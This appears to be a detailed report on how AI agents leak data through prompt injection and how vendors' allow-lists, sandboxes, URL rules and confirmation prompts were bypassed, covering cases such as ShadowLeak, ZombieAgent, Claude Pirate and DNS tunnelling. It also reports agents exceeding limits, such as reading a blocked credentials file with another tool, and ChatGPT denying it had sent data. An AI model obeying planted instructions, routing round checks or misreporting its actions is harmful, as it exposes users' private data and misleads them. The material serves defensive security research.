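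Many users have reduced or turned off these questions, according to other data from Anthropic. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Asking too often may therefore lead users to turn off the prompts even for important actions.

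### Where asking helps

The evidence for confirmation is strongest for payments. OpenAI's agents ask about them almost every time, and the policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Most people also make few enough payments in a day to look at each one, and they can check an item and a price quickly. However, OpenAI's tests measure only the agent's behaviour, not whether a real user would notice the wrong item.

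Anthropic has some evidence about how users respond to approval requests. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. People evidently read a plan because it comes once and describes the work in ordinary language. But many of the rejections may come from users who would prefer a different design, and those users won't necessarily recognise an attack in a plan.

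The experiment with testers gives limited support to asking users less often. Testers caught more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts, but they still missed about five in six, so asking less often evidently isn't enough by itself. An unfamiliar recipient on a short email should be easier to notice than a bad shell command, but the experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic still recommends human review when the stakes are high. It advises users of its browser agent to supervise closely, or to approve each action themselves, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. It also wrote that switching to Claude Code's automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

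The check is a second model that decides in the user's place. It sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files Claude has read, so a stranger's text can't influence it directly. In Anthropic's early tests, it let through 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted.

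In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as consent to delete part of it. Asking the user a specific question before deleting anything would settle whether they agree.

Anthropic has since gone further and designed the check in Claude Code never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want to send them anyway must run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode.

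In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automatic mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. In Claude Code's version, when the check blocks an action, Claude tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each step.

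## September 2025 to early 2026: lists of trusted sites and sealed sandboxes

A user or a second model that approves each action will sometimes approve the wrong one. Developers can rely less on these approvals by limiting where an agent can send data. The ability to send is generally the easiest of the lethal trifecta's three conditions to remove, as Willison argued in a post tagged “exfiltration-attacks”. Few useful agents can work without sending anything, so developers usually block most sending and allow a few exceptions.

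They do this mainly with two hard rules. One is an allow-list, which names the only domains that an agent, or the window displaying its answers, may contact. (A domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as google.com.) Software blocks requests to any other domain. Microsoft's Content-Security-Policy for Bing Chat was an early allow-list for images.

Assistants write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and such a program could contact a server without anything appearing in the chat. Developers therefore run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment on an isolated machine, and block all outbound traffic or allow it only to a few listed domains.

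An allow-list protects data only if no attacker can collect what an agent sends to a listed domain, and a sandbox does so only if its designers have closed every route a program inside could use to communicate with the outside. Between September 2025 and March 2026, security researchers showed that one or the other of these conditions was not met in products from Salesforce, Google, Superhuman, Anthropic and OpenAI.

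### A trusted domain changes hands

Salesforce's Agentforce agents work with the customer records that companies keep in Salesforce software. *ForcedLeak* (Noma Labs, 2025) describes an attack on Agentforce that began with a public web form. Companies use these forms at trade shows and on their websites to collect the details of possible customers, known as leads. The name and email fields held at most 80 characters, but the description field held 42,000, which left plenty of room for planted instructions.

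Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to look up the new lead and answer their questions. The agent then also followed the planted text, collecting the email addresses of the company's other leads and putting them into the web address of an image. The same method had worked against ChatGPT in 2023.

Salesforce had a Content-Security-Policy that should have stopped the browser from fetching the image. But one domain on the policy's allow-list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, so the browser sent the email addresses to Noma's server. Salesforce had assumed that a trusted domain would keep the same owner, but a domain can change owners after its registration lapses and still stay on the allow-list until someone removes it.

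Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, Salesforce regained control of the domain, which corrected only one entry on the list of trusted sites, and changed the design to stop its agents' output from going to untrusted domains. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that from 8 September, each customer's administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption.

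Administrators can also set what each domain is trusted for. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises them to forbid images from a listed domain unless the agent is meant to show them. This is sensible because images, unlike links, load without a click. In the same weeks, Salesforce began requiring confirmation for more Agentforce actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*.

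The new rule is still a list of domains, so someone has to notice when one of them changes hands. PromptArmor also warns against wildcards, which cover every address under a domain, for domains that host material from the public. Salesforce's old policy had wildcards for cloud services that rent space to anyone, so an attacker might not have needed to spend the $5. Noma did not report trying this.

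### Trusted domains that anyone can use

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed its display to load images from docs.google.com. Google owns that domain, but anyone can use Google Forms, which is hosted there, to create a questionnaire and read the answers. A link to a form can have the answer already filled in, and opening the link can submit that answer.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Superhuman's AI assistant to summarise recent mail. One message, which the user has not opened, contains planted instructions that lead the assistant to display an "image". The image's address is a link to the attacker's Google Form, filled in with text from other emails. When the browser tries to fetch the image, Google records that text as a response to the form.

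PromptArmor extracted the full text of several sensitive emails in one reply and parts of more than 40 emails in another. Superhuman's rule allowed pictures from the domain, but strangers could also collect data through it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and released its first patch a day later, a response that PromptArmor praised. Superhuman released more patches in January after PromptArmor reported further findings. PromptArmor did not say how any of the patches worked, so it is unclear whether Superhuman just removed Google's domain from the list or changed the way it checked images.

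The same trick worked in the spring against Codex, a programming agent that OpenAI had just extended to everyday tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a planted email made Codex submit the full contents of other emails to a Google form. PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 21 April 2026 and published it a month later, after OpenAI had fixed it.

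PromptArmor did not say what rule, if any, Codex had applied to images. But the Superhuman case had been public for three months, and Willison had explained its cause on his blog the day it was published. A fix in one company's product does not protect other companies' products, and each developer has to find out separately what strangers can do on a popular site.

In Antigravity, Google's code editor, an agent can open a browser to test the program it is writing. Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes two checks on this browser. The first looks up each site in a list of dangerous sites on Google's servers, and refuses access if the servers don't respond. The second is an allow-list in a text file on the user's computer, which the user can edit.

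Antigravity's default allow-list included a public service that logs web requests. Anyone can create an address there and see every request sent to it. Programmers use such services to check what their software is sending, which may be why Google listed one. It was a very poor choice for a list meant to prevent leaks, because an attacker could create an address and read any data the agent sent to it.

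PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, from November 2025, describes the resulting attack. A user gave the agent a web page that appeared to explain how to connect a program to an Oracle product. Hidden text on the page made the agent collect pieces of the user's code and the credentials for a cloud account, put them in a web address at the logging service, and open that address. PromptArmor used Google's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when a person should review its work.

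Google mainly responded by warning users, when they first opened Antigravity, that the agent might leak data. PromptArmor didn't report the attack privately because Google had already indicated that it knew about the risk. Willison noted that Google's page for bug reporters listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

According to Magid and Kupchik's *The Space Race* (2026), Google had fixed three other flaws in Antigravity by February and left two alone because it did not think they crossed a security boundary. But the logging service was still on the default list in March 2026, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, a secondary source. If that is right, Google had not removed even this one entry four months after PromptArmor's report.

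### When the developer has to trust its own service

Salesforce and Google could remove an unsafe entry from their lists of trusted sites. Anthropic had a harder problem because the data leaked through its own domain, which Claude needed to access.

By October 2025, Claude could run code in a sandbox with limited network access. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, this access was on by default for certain plans. The default setting was called "Package managers only", after the services programmers use to download standard components, but its list of allowed sites also included the address other programs use to reach Anthropic's services.

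Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger exploited this entry. Anyone can open an Anthropic account, and one of the services at that address stores files for account holders. Each upload includes a key, a kind of password that determines which account receives the file. Rehberger's planted instructions had Claude save the victim's latest conversation to a file and upload it with his key, so the file went to his account. Each upload can be up to 30 megabytes, far more than an attacker can fit into the address of an image.

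The attack worked on Rehberger's first try. Claude then refused the instructions for a while, apparently because the visible key made them look suspicious, until he found a way around the refusals.

When he reported the flaw on 25 October, Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue that its security reporting programme did not cover. OpenAI had dismissed his report on ChatGPT's memory in 2024 for much the same reason. Anthropic reversed its decision five days later and blamed a process error.

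The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's computer. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the launch, demonstrated an attack in which a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a skill file found online. The skill file contained an attacker's instructions, hidden in tiny white type. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval.

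PromptArmor ran that demonstration on Haiku, a smaller Claude model. In a separate test, it got Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route, although that model was known to resist prompt injections better.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer that serves as its sandbox. Anthropic later said that traffic to its own service now passes through a program inside the virtual machine. The program accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender.

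Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because, on its servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as any other customer's. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction in October, that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's repair changed the design more than any other that the companies or researchers described. Its software used to check only which domain a request was going to, and it now also checks whose account the request will use. Anthropic concluded that developers should treat each entry on an allow-list as a "capability grant", because the entry permits everything anyone can do through that domain. It also noted that the standard isolation software had worked, but the filter Anthropic had written itself had failed.

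### Ways out that the rule did not cover

Even a perfect list of trusted sites can't stop traffic that isn't checked against it. Superhuman's assistant could search the web and open pages to answer questions, and no list limited which pages it opened. PromptArmor showed that a planted email could make the assistant open an address on the attacker's domain with private text attached. In Superhuman Go, a related product that can read web pages and connected accounts, the display also loaded images from the attacker's site.

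Antigravity's browser list had the same limitation. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that the agent could read web pages with another tool that needed no approval. Antigravity inherited this weakness from Windsurf, an earlier code editor, where researchers had known about it since at least May 2025. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) reported another leak that June, through images displayed in the chat.

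Antigravity's limits on reading files had a similar gap. A default setting stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening the file where PromptArmor's test user kept credentials. After that attempt failed, the agent read the file with a different tool that the setting did not cover.

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), by the security company Check Point's research team, describes a route out of OpenAI's sandbox for ChatGPT, which was meant to block all direct connections to the internet. The sandbox blocked Check Point's ordinary attempts to connect, but its designers had left the domain name system (DNS) open.

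Before a computer contacts a site, it uses DNS, the internet's directory, to look up the numerical address for the site's name. Other servers forward the lookup until it reaches one that can answer it, and the owner of a domain can run that server. The owner can therefore see the names that people look up under the domain, including a made-up name that contains someone's private data. Network engineers call this way of sending data DNS tunnelling, and it is much older than AI assistants. ChatGPT's sandbox blocked connections to sites but still allowed DNS lookups.

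Check Point's attack began with a prompt that the user pasted into the chat, perhaps copied from a website that promised better results from ChatGPT. An attacker could also build the instructions into a customised version of ChatGPT. Check Point made one that acted as a personal doctor, and a test user gave it laboratory results and symptoms. It sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to Check Point's server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't.

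The user saw no request for approval either. ChatGPT shows such a request before it sends data through the outbound actions OpenAI knows about, but OpenAI had treated the sandbox as sealed. A confirmation rule, like a sandbox, therefore depends on the developer knowing every way data can leave.

Each DNS lookup carries little data, but that can be enough to leak something sensitive, such as a patient's name and diagnosis. A language model can pick out such details from a long document before sending them. The answers to the lookups could also carry data back in, and Check Point used them to run its own commands in the sandbox, outside the chat and its safety checks.

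OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, over a month before Check Point published. Check Point didn't describe the fix, so it is unclear whether OpenAI blocked lookups altogether or only filtered them.

### A domain is not a recipient

Unlike an email address, which identifies the recipient fairly well, a domain identifies only who runs the server, and that company may store or publish data for millions of other people. Both services worked correctly when Google passed Superhuman's emails to the person who had created the form and Anthropic put Claude's upload into the account that matched the key. Rehberger had exploited the same weakness in 2024 by renting storage from a company whose domain passed ChatGPT's url_safe check.

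Before adding a domain, a developer therefore needs to know who can read what a visitor sends there. That can be hard to find out for a large site with hundreds of features, and the answer may change whenever the site adds another. Developers who use Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages can restrict it to chosen domains. Willison thought this could be safe if none of those domains could be used to leak data, but called finding such domains "a tricky proposition".

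A trusted site can also pass data on through a redirect, a reply that sends the visitor to a different address. Websites use redirects to count clicks or move pages, for example. Some have an open redirect, which forwards visitors to any address written into the link. If the software checks only the first address, an attacker can use a link to a listed site to send the request on to an unlisted one.

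Developers can close this gap by checking every address along the way. But that does not help if the listed server fetches the other address and returns the result, because the user's browser then contacts only the listed server. PromptArmor has advised one company whose product loads images through such a server to make sure nobody can use the server to bypass the list. According to a commenter in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (2025), an online discussion of PromptArmor's article, the logging service on Antigravity's list can also redirect visitors anywhere.

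### What a short list still stops, and what it costs

Lists of trusted sites and network blocks can stop attacks that guardrails inside the model miss. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff with a fake request for help. An employee agreed to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

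Anthropic's trained refusals and classifiers are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had entered the instructions, so they had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either blocking the outbound request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach. It did not report repeating the test with those limits, but an effective block on unlisted domains would have stopped that request however the prompt was worded.

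Such limits can also reduce how often the agent has to ask the user for permission, which may ease approval fatigue. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that blocks network access by default and lets the agent work more freely inside it. The company says this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

Even a flawed list forces the attacker to find a listed site that will pass on the data, whereas without a list any server will do, as Superhuman's web search showed. But finding such a site can be very easy. Noma spent only $5, and the attacks on Superhuman and Claude needed only an account that anyone could open.

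Short lists also interfere with ordinary work. Salesforce's customers had to find out which domains their agents relied on before the new rule broke something. In *Browser Allow List not available*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user who has added hundreds of addresses by hand asks how to add several at once. An agent that does open-ended research can't keep to a short list, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need.

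People who find a rule too strict may switch it off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. A user of the programming tool Cursor complained on the company's forum about having to approve each site (*Web lookups now require authorization per site?*). The reply suggested a setting that turns off these prompts, with a warning that the agent could then visit any site and send data there without asking.

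The user wondered whether Cursor could give each site a trust score instead. That would make the list easier to maintain, but Google's domain would presumably score very well, so it would not have protected Superhuman's users. The user also suggested stopping anyone from inserting data into the web address, rather than restricting which sites are allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built similar rules.

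## June 2025 to July 2026: rules about exact addresses, and the leaks that obeyed them

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began to control which exact addresses an agent may open on any site, instead of listing trusted domains. An address can contain private data only if someone writes the data into it, so an agent that never writes or changes addresses should be unable to leak anything through them.

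Researchers still leaked data from both companies' assistants without breaking these rules. The assistant only chose which address to open next, and the attacker's server recorded the choices.

### One email to Deep Research

Deep Research, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2025, spends up to half an hour reading websites and documents before it writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail and other accounts. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security company Radware, describes how a single email made the agent send personal data from an inbox to an attacker.

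The inbox in the demonstration held a genuine message with an employee's name and home address, and an email from the attacker that looked like routine office business. Tiny or white type could hide the attacker's instructions from a human reader. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages, put the employee's details into a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address. The user saw no request for approval and nothing unusual on the screen.

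Radware's researchers needed many attempts to get that far. The model refused a plain request to send the data and several disguised ones. It also treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. When the researchers did get the model to try opening the address, the request often failed, apparently because of further restrictions. But these restrictions were inconsistent, so an agent that kept trying sometimes got through.

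The last obstacle was that the agent would not put readable personal data in an address. It did put the data there once the email included a reason to convert it into another notation first. According to Radware, the model converted the data itself, so whatever checked the request afterwards received only a harmless-looking string of characters.

These safeguards relied on the model's judgement or on a filter that behaved inconsistently, so none was a hard rule. OpenAI's url_safe check from 2023 was stricter, but it covered images in the chat window. Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that the agent itself opened.

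*The Framing Gap* (2026) measured how much a model's refusals can depend on wording when planted instructions ask an agent for a secret. Leaks fell from 31.9 per cent to none when the model's own instructions said to keep the secret confidential "in any form". The rate was 48.8 per cent when they listed specific forbidden behaviours without that general clause. A model that withholds a home address in plain text may therefore still reveal it in encoded form.

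The request in ShadowLeak came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so a company monitoring its employees' laptops and network traffic would have seen nothing, and a Content-Security-Policy would not have applied. Radware recommended software that continuously compares what an agent does with what its user asked for. Radware sells such software and so has an interest in recommending it, though Anthropic's automatic mode works on a similar principle.

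Radware reported a 100 per cent success rate in repeated tests but did not say how many it ran. It also chose the contents of the inbox and a user request that closely matched the attacker's email. The figure shows that a polished attack worked reliably against Deep Research that summer, but it does not measure how often a malicious email would succeed against ordinary users, who might never make such a request.

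Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### Spelling with finished addresses

OpenAI responded to the attack by requiring ChatGPT to open addresses exactly as it found them, even if it was instructed to add something. That stopped ShadowLeak, which needed the agent to write the employee's details into the address.

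Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, got past the new rule by late September. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email containing prebuilt addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening these addresses one after another, exactly as supplied, which the rule allowed. The attacker could then read the data in the server's log.

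The private data determined which address ChatGPT opened next, so each choice revealed some of that data, as in Rehberger's 2023 test of url_safe. OpenAI had assumed that an unchanged address can't leak anything.

Goodin (2026), in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, writes that OpenAI's developers had failed to restrict adding a single letter to an address. But by Radware's account, ChatGPT added nothing, because the letter was already there. A stricter ban on additions would therefore not have helped.

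Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and sent an improved version of the attack three days later, again claiming a success rate of 100 per cent. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded it to OpenAI. The claim therefore has more support than ShadowLeak's figure had, although reproducing an attack confirms that it works without establishing how often. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

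### Memory again

Babo also used ChatGPT's memory to make the leak permanent, as Rehberger had done in 2024. By the time of Babo's attack, OpenAI had added two restrictions. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat, so a planted email could not make it save a lasting note. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's address that came from its memory.

The first barrier worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. Babo therefore planted the notes through a file the user shared with ChatGPT. One note made ChatGPT read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and another made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The second barrier did not apply because the addresses were in the email, not the memory. Once the notes were in place, ChatGPT leaked data before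 it answered each question.

Radware showed that the planted notes could do harm without sending anything, so no rule about web addresses would prevent it. In one demonstration, the notes changed a medical history that ChatGPT had stored, and ChatGPT then gave dangerous advice.

The attack could also spread, because ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the user's inbox and the attacker's server then sent the same malicious email to each of them. In the worm that Greshake and colleagues imagined in 2023, the assistant forwards the email itself, so a confirmation before sending could stop it. In this attack, ChatGPT only opened web pages, and the attacker's server sent the emails.

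### What one choice can carry

If an agent can open any one of N addresses, each request can leak at most log₂(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. ZombieAgent used 37 addresses, one for each of the 26 letters, the 10 digits and the space, so each request could leak up to log₂(37), or about 5.2 bits. A name of nine characters, counting the space, needs nine requests, which can leak up to 9 × 5.2, or about 47 bits.

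A longer list of addresses reduces the number of requests needed, but only slowly, because the list has to double in length for each request to carry one more bit.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a nine-character name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 47 |
| 37 (one per character) | 5.2 | 9 |
| 1,369 (one per pair of characters) | 10.4 | 5 |
| 50,653 (one per group of three) | 15.6 | 3 |

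To send the whole name in one request, as ShadowLeak could, the attacker would need 37⁹ finished addresses, or about 130 trillion. With only 37, the agent needs a separate request for every character, so an email of 2,000 characters takes 2,000 requests. An agent that can write its own addresses may fit a couple of hundred characters into each request. The ban on altering addresses was therefore a real improvement even though Babo got past it, because leaking a long text became slow and should be easy for a monitoring system to notice.

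But the most valuable secrets are often short. A six-digit login code can be leaked in six requests, and whether somebody has a particular illness is a single bit. The attacker can learn that bit from which of two addresses the agent opens, or from whether it opens a single address at all. A limit on the number of requests would help protect long documents but do almost nothing to protect a diagnosis.

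### Opening each address only once

Rehberger later proposed two ways to make such leaks harder, in his Embrace The Red post about OpenAI's defences. The agent could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. The software could also cache each page, keeping a copy for a few minutes and reusing it, so that a second visit during that time never reaches the attacker's server.

In both cases the attacker sees each address at most once, so repeated letters disappear. The name "Hannah" would arrive as "han". However, the example in Radware's report, "Zvika Doe", has no repeated letters, so it would arrive complete.

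In theory, the limit hardly reduces what a short sequence can carry. The agent can open nine different addresses out of 37 in 37 × 36 × … × 29 orders, which is about 45 bits, compared with 47 when repeats are possible. The limit affects long messages more, because the attacker eventually runs out of addresses. Once the agent has opened all 37, it has sent at most about 143 bits, or some 27 characters, whereas repeated visits could go on for ever. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which addresses the agent opened, which is at most 37 bits.

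An attacker can avoid running out of addresses by supplying more of them. One version of ZombieAgent already had a separate address for each character at each position. Babo designed it that way to preserve the order of the letters, but it also means the agent never needs the same address twice. The nine-character name then requires 333 addresses (9 × 37), and a 500-character paragraph requires 18,500.

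Refusing repeat visits therefore means that this kind of attack needs a longer list of addresses for a longer secret. Such a list is easy to supply if the attacker can invent addresses and put them in an email, but much harder if every address has to be public before the attack begins, as OpenAI's next rule required.

### An address that a crawler has already seen

OpenAI stopped ZombieAgent by limiting which links from emails ChatGPT would open. According to Goodin, a link had to appear in a well-known public index or meet another condition. This was OpenAI's second change in five months in response to a specific attack by the company that devised ZombieAgent. Critics call this kind of repair ad hoc.

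On 28 January 2026 OpenAI published a more general rule, under which an agent may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded exactly that address. The crawler is a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it hasn't recorded the address, the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to decide.

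The crawler can't see users' conversations or accounts, so it could have recorded an address containing private text only if somebody had already published it, in which case the text was no longer secret. The site's popularity or reputation doesn't matter, which avoids the problem Superhuman had with Google's domain.

OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of well-known sites. A listed site can redirect to an unlisted one, and a short list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's own rule can also produce unnecessary warnings, though probably fewer. A newly published page or a private link to an order is unlikely to be in the index, so users may see warnings about harmless pages that matter to them.

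The warning tells the user that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. Because the software writes the warning, an attacker can't easily get the model to soften it, as was possible with the question Operator asked about the false survey. But the user still has to judge the address. They might notice a name in it, but not the converted data that ShadowLeak sent, because many ordinary addresses also contain long strings of meaningless characters. A single letter at the end would look even more innocent, although a series of 20 warnings should make the user suspicious.

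OpenAI claimed only that the rule stops quiet leaks through the address itself, and it doesn't stop all of those. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, concedes that an agent can still leak data by choosing among addresses that are all in the index. Rehberger pointed out that a fairly large website or blog probably already has enough indexed pages for this, and that an attacker could use thousands of them to represent more than single letters.

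The capacity formula is therefore the same as before, but N is now the number of the attacker's pages that the crawler has recorded. The attacker has to create these pages and wait for the crawler to record them before the attack. Combined with a ban on repeat visits, this would make long documents hard to steal, but short secrets would remain exposed. Rehberger called the rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

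He also dated the new defences to around August 2025, but ZombieAgent worked until December. There was no reason for Babo's addresses to be in a public index, so OpenAI probably extended the index check to different features in stages.

There is a little evidence on how well ChatGPT's current protections work. *The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, reports no leaks in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, while the model tested outside the product leaked in up to 100 per cent of trials. If the trials were independent, 48 without a leak are still compatible with a true leak rate of about 6 per cent. The researchers could not see inside the product and did not say what stopped the leaks, which may have been the address rule, a classifier or something else.

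### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic had published its own rule on 10 September 2025, when it released web_fetch, a tool that lets Claude read web pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that Claude cannot make up addresses. As a hard rule, it can open only those that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user message, the results of the developer's own tools, search results, or a page that web_fetch returned earlier.

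Willison (2025) liked the design and tested it in the Claude app, where it blocked an address that Claude had constructed. He saw a weakness in counting everything in a "user message" as the user's choice. Developers often paste emails or documents into that message, so it can also contain an outsider's addresses.

Anthropic's rule is closer to OpenAI's rule from the same months than to the one OpenAI published in January. It depends on whether an address has appeared in the conversation, and an attacker whose text Claude reads can make any address appear there. Anthropic acknowledged that some risk remained and advised developers who were worried about leaks to switch the tool off, restrict it to safe domains, or limit the number of pages it could open. There was no page limit by default, but a limit of five pages, each chosen from 37 addresses, would hold a leak to about 26 bits, or five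 characters.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Claude could leak private data while obeying the rule. He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, where he told Claude that it had to identify its user and gave it links arranged by letter. Claude opened the link for the first letter of the user's name, which led to a page of links for the second. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, all from Claude's memories of earlier conversations (Willison, 2026). The website showed these pages only to Claude's fetching tool, so a person checking the site would probably have noticed nothing.

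The links made this attack more flexible than ZombieAgent, because the server could generate each page when Claude requested it and Paul did not need to put hundreds of addresses in one email. Caching pages or refusing repeat visits would not have stopped the attack, since every address included the letters Claude had already chosen and was therefore new. OpenAI's index rule would probably have blocked these addresses or at least triggered a warning, because a crawler is unlikely to have recorded every partial spelling of someone's name.

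Since the tool's release, Anthropic had documented the permission that Paul used, and its *Web fetch tool* still listed it in June 2026. Radware had published ZombieAgent in January, which could have prompted other companies to check whether their own products allowed the same choice among addresses. Anthropic apparently did check. According to Willison, it declined to pay Paul a reward because it had already found the problem itself, but it had not yet fixed it when Paul used it.

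It then stopped web_fetch in the Claude app from following links in the pages it had fetched. Claude can still open an address if the user supplies it or the search tool returns it. As a result, Claude can no longer go from an index page to the article it needs unless a search also finds that article.

אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the attack, argues that this change closed one channel but left the underlying condition in place. The web_fetch tool can only request pages, yet Claude used it to send data out. The objection is right in principle, because Claude's choice of which search result to open can also convey data. In practice, though, an attacker would now have to get many pages into a search engine and have Claude's searches return them. That is close to the leak that OpenAI's paper concedes, although the two companies began with different rules.

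Both rules also apply only to tools that check them. In September 2025 the office software company Notion released agents with a web search tool that accepted addresses as well as search terms. Willison passed on a report by Abi Raghuram that hidden text in a document could make such an agent send out a list of clients through this tool. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.

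### Different rules for developers

On 7 October 2026, Anthropic added an address rule to Managed Agents, its service for running agents that developers build. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), these agents can now fetch only addresses that have appeared in the session. The rule allows addresses from a page that web_fetch returned earlier, a permission Anthropic had removed from the Claude app in July.

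The same is true by default for developers who use web_fetch directly. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese version of the tool's documentation, describes a newer setting that lets developers exclude certain sources, including pages fetched earlier. Anthropic presumably left the permission on because many research agents depend on following links. But developers who don't know about the coffee shop case have little reason to look for the setting.

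The documentation also explains how an address that Claude made up can get past the rule. web_fetch accepts addresses that appear in the results of a developer's own tools, and some tools repeat their input, for instance in an error message. If Claude gives such a tool a made-up address, the address can come back as a tool result, which web_fetch will accept. Developers can exclude the results of a particular tool, or of all their own tools. In Managed Agents, of all tool results, only those from web search and web_fetch count as a source of addresses.

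Web_fetch now also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the same one appears in the developer's instructions or the user's own text. This protects passwords and keys even if another check fails. However, it would miss a key spelled out across separate requests, because no single address would contain enough of the key to recognise.

Developers could already restrict network access from the sandbox where a managed agent runs its code. In the October release, Anthropic also extended that restriction to web search and web_fetch. Two weeks later, it let administrators turn web_fetch off for a whole organisation or restrict it to chosen domains. In Managed Agents, a redirect has to pass the domain check too.

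### Lockdown Mode

If an agent never contacts a live website, an attacker can't learn anything from which page it chooses. OpenAI offers this restriction as an option called Lockdown Mode, in which ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI announced the mode for organisations on 13 February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

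This is a stronger use of caching than the one Rehberger proposed, because if OpenAI already has a copy of the page, the attacker's server receives no request from the conversation. That holds however many addresses are available, and however many pages the agent reads and in whatever order. If the software instead fills the cache when the agent first asks for a page, that first request still reaches the attacker.

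Users lose many features in exchange. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the mode switches off Deep Research (which ShadowLeak attacked) and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. ChatGPT may not show images, and search results may be old or missing. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services where such access conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them not to allow actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see.

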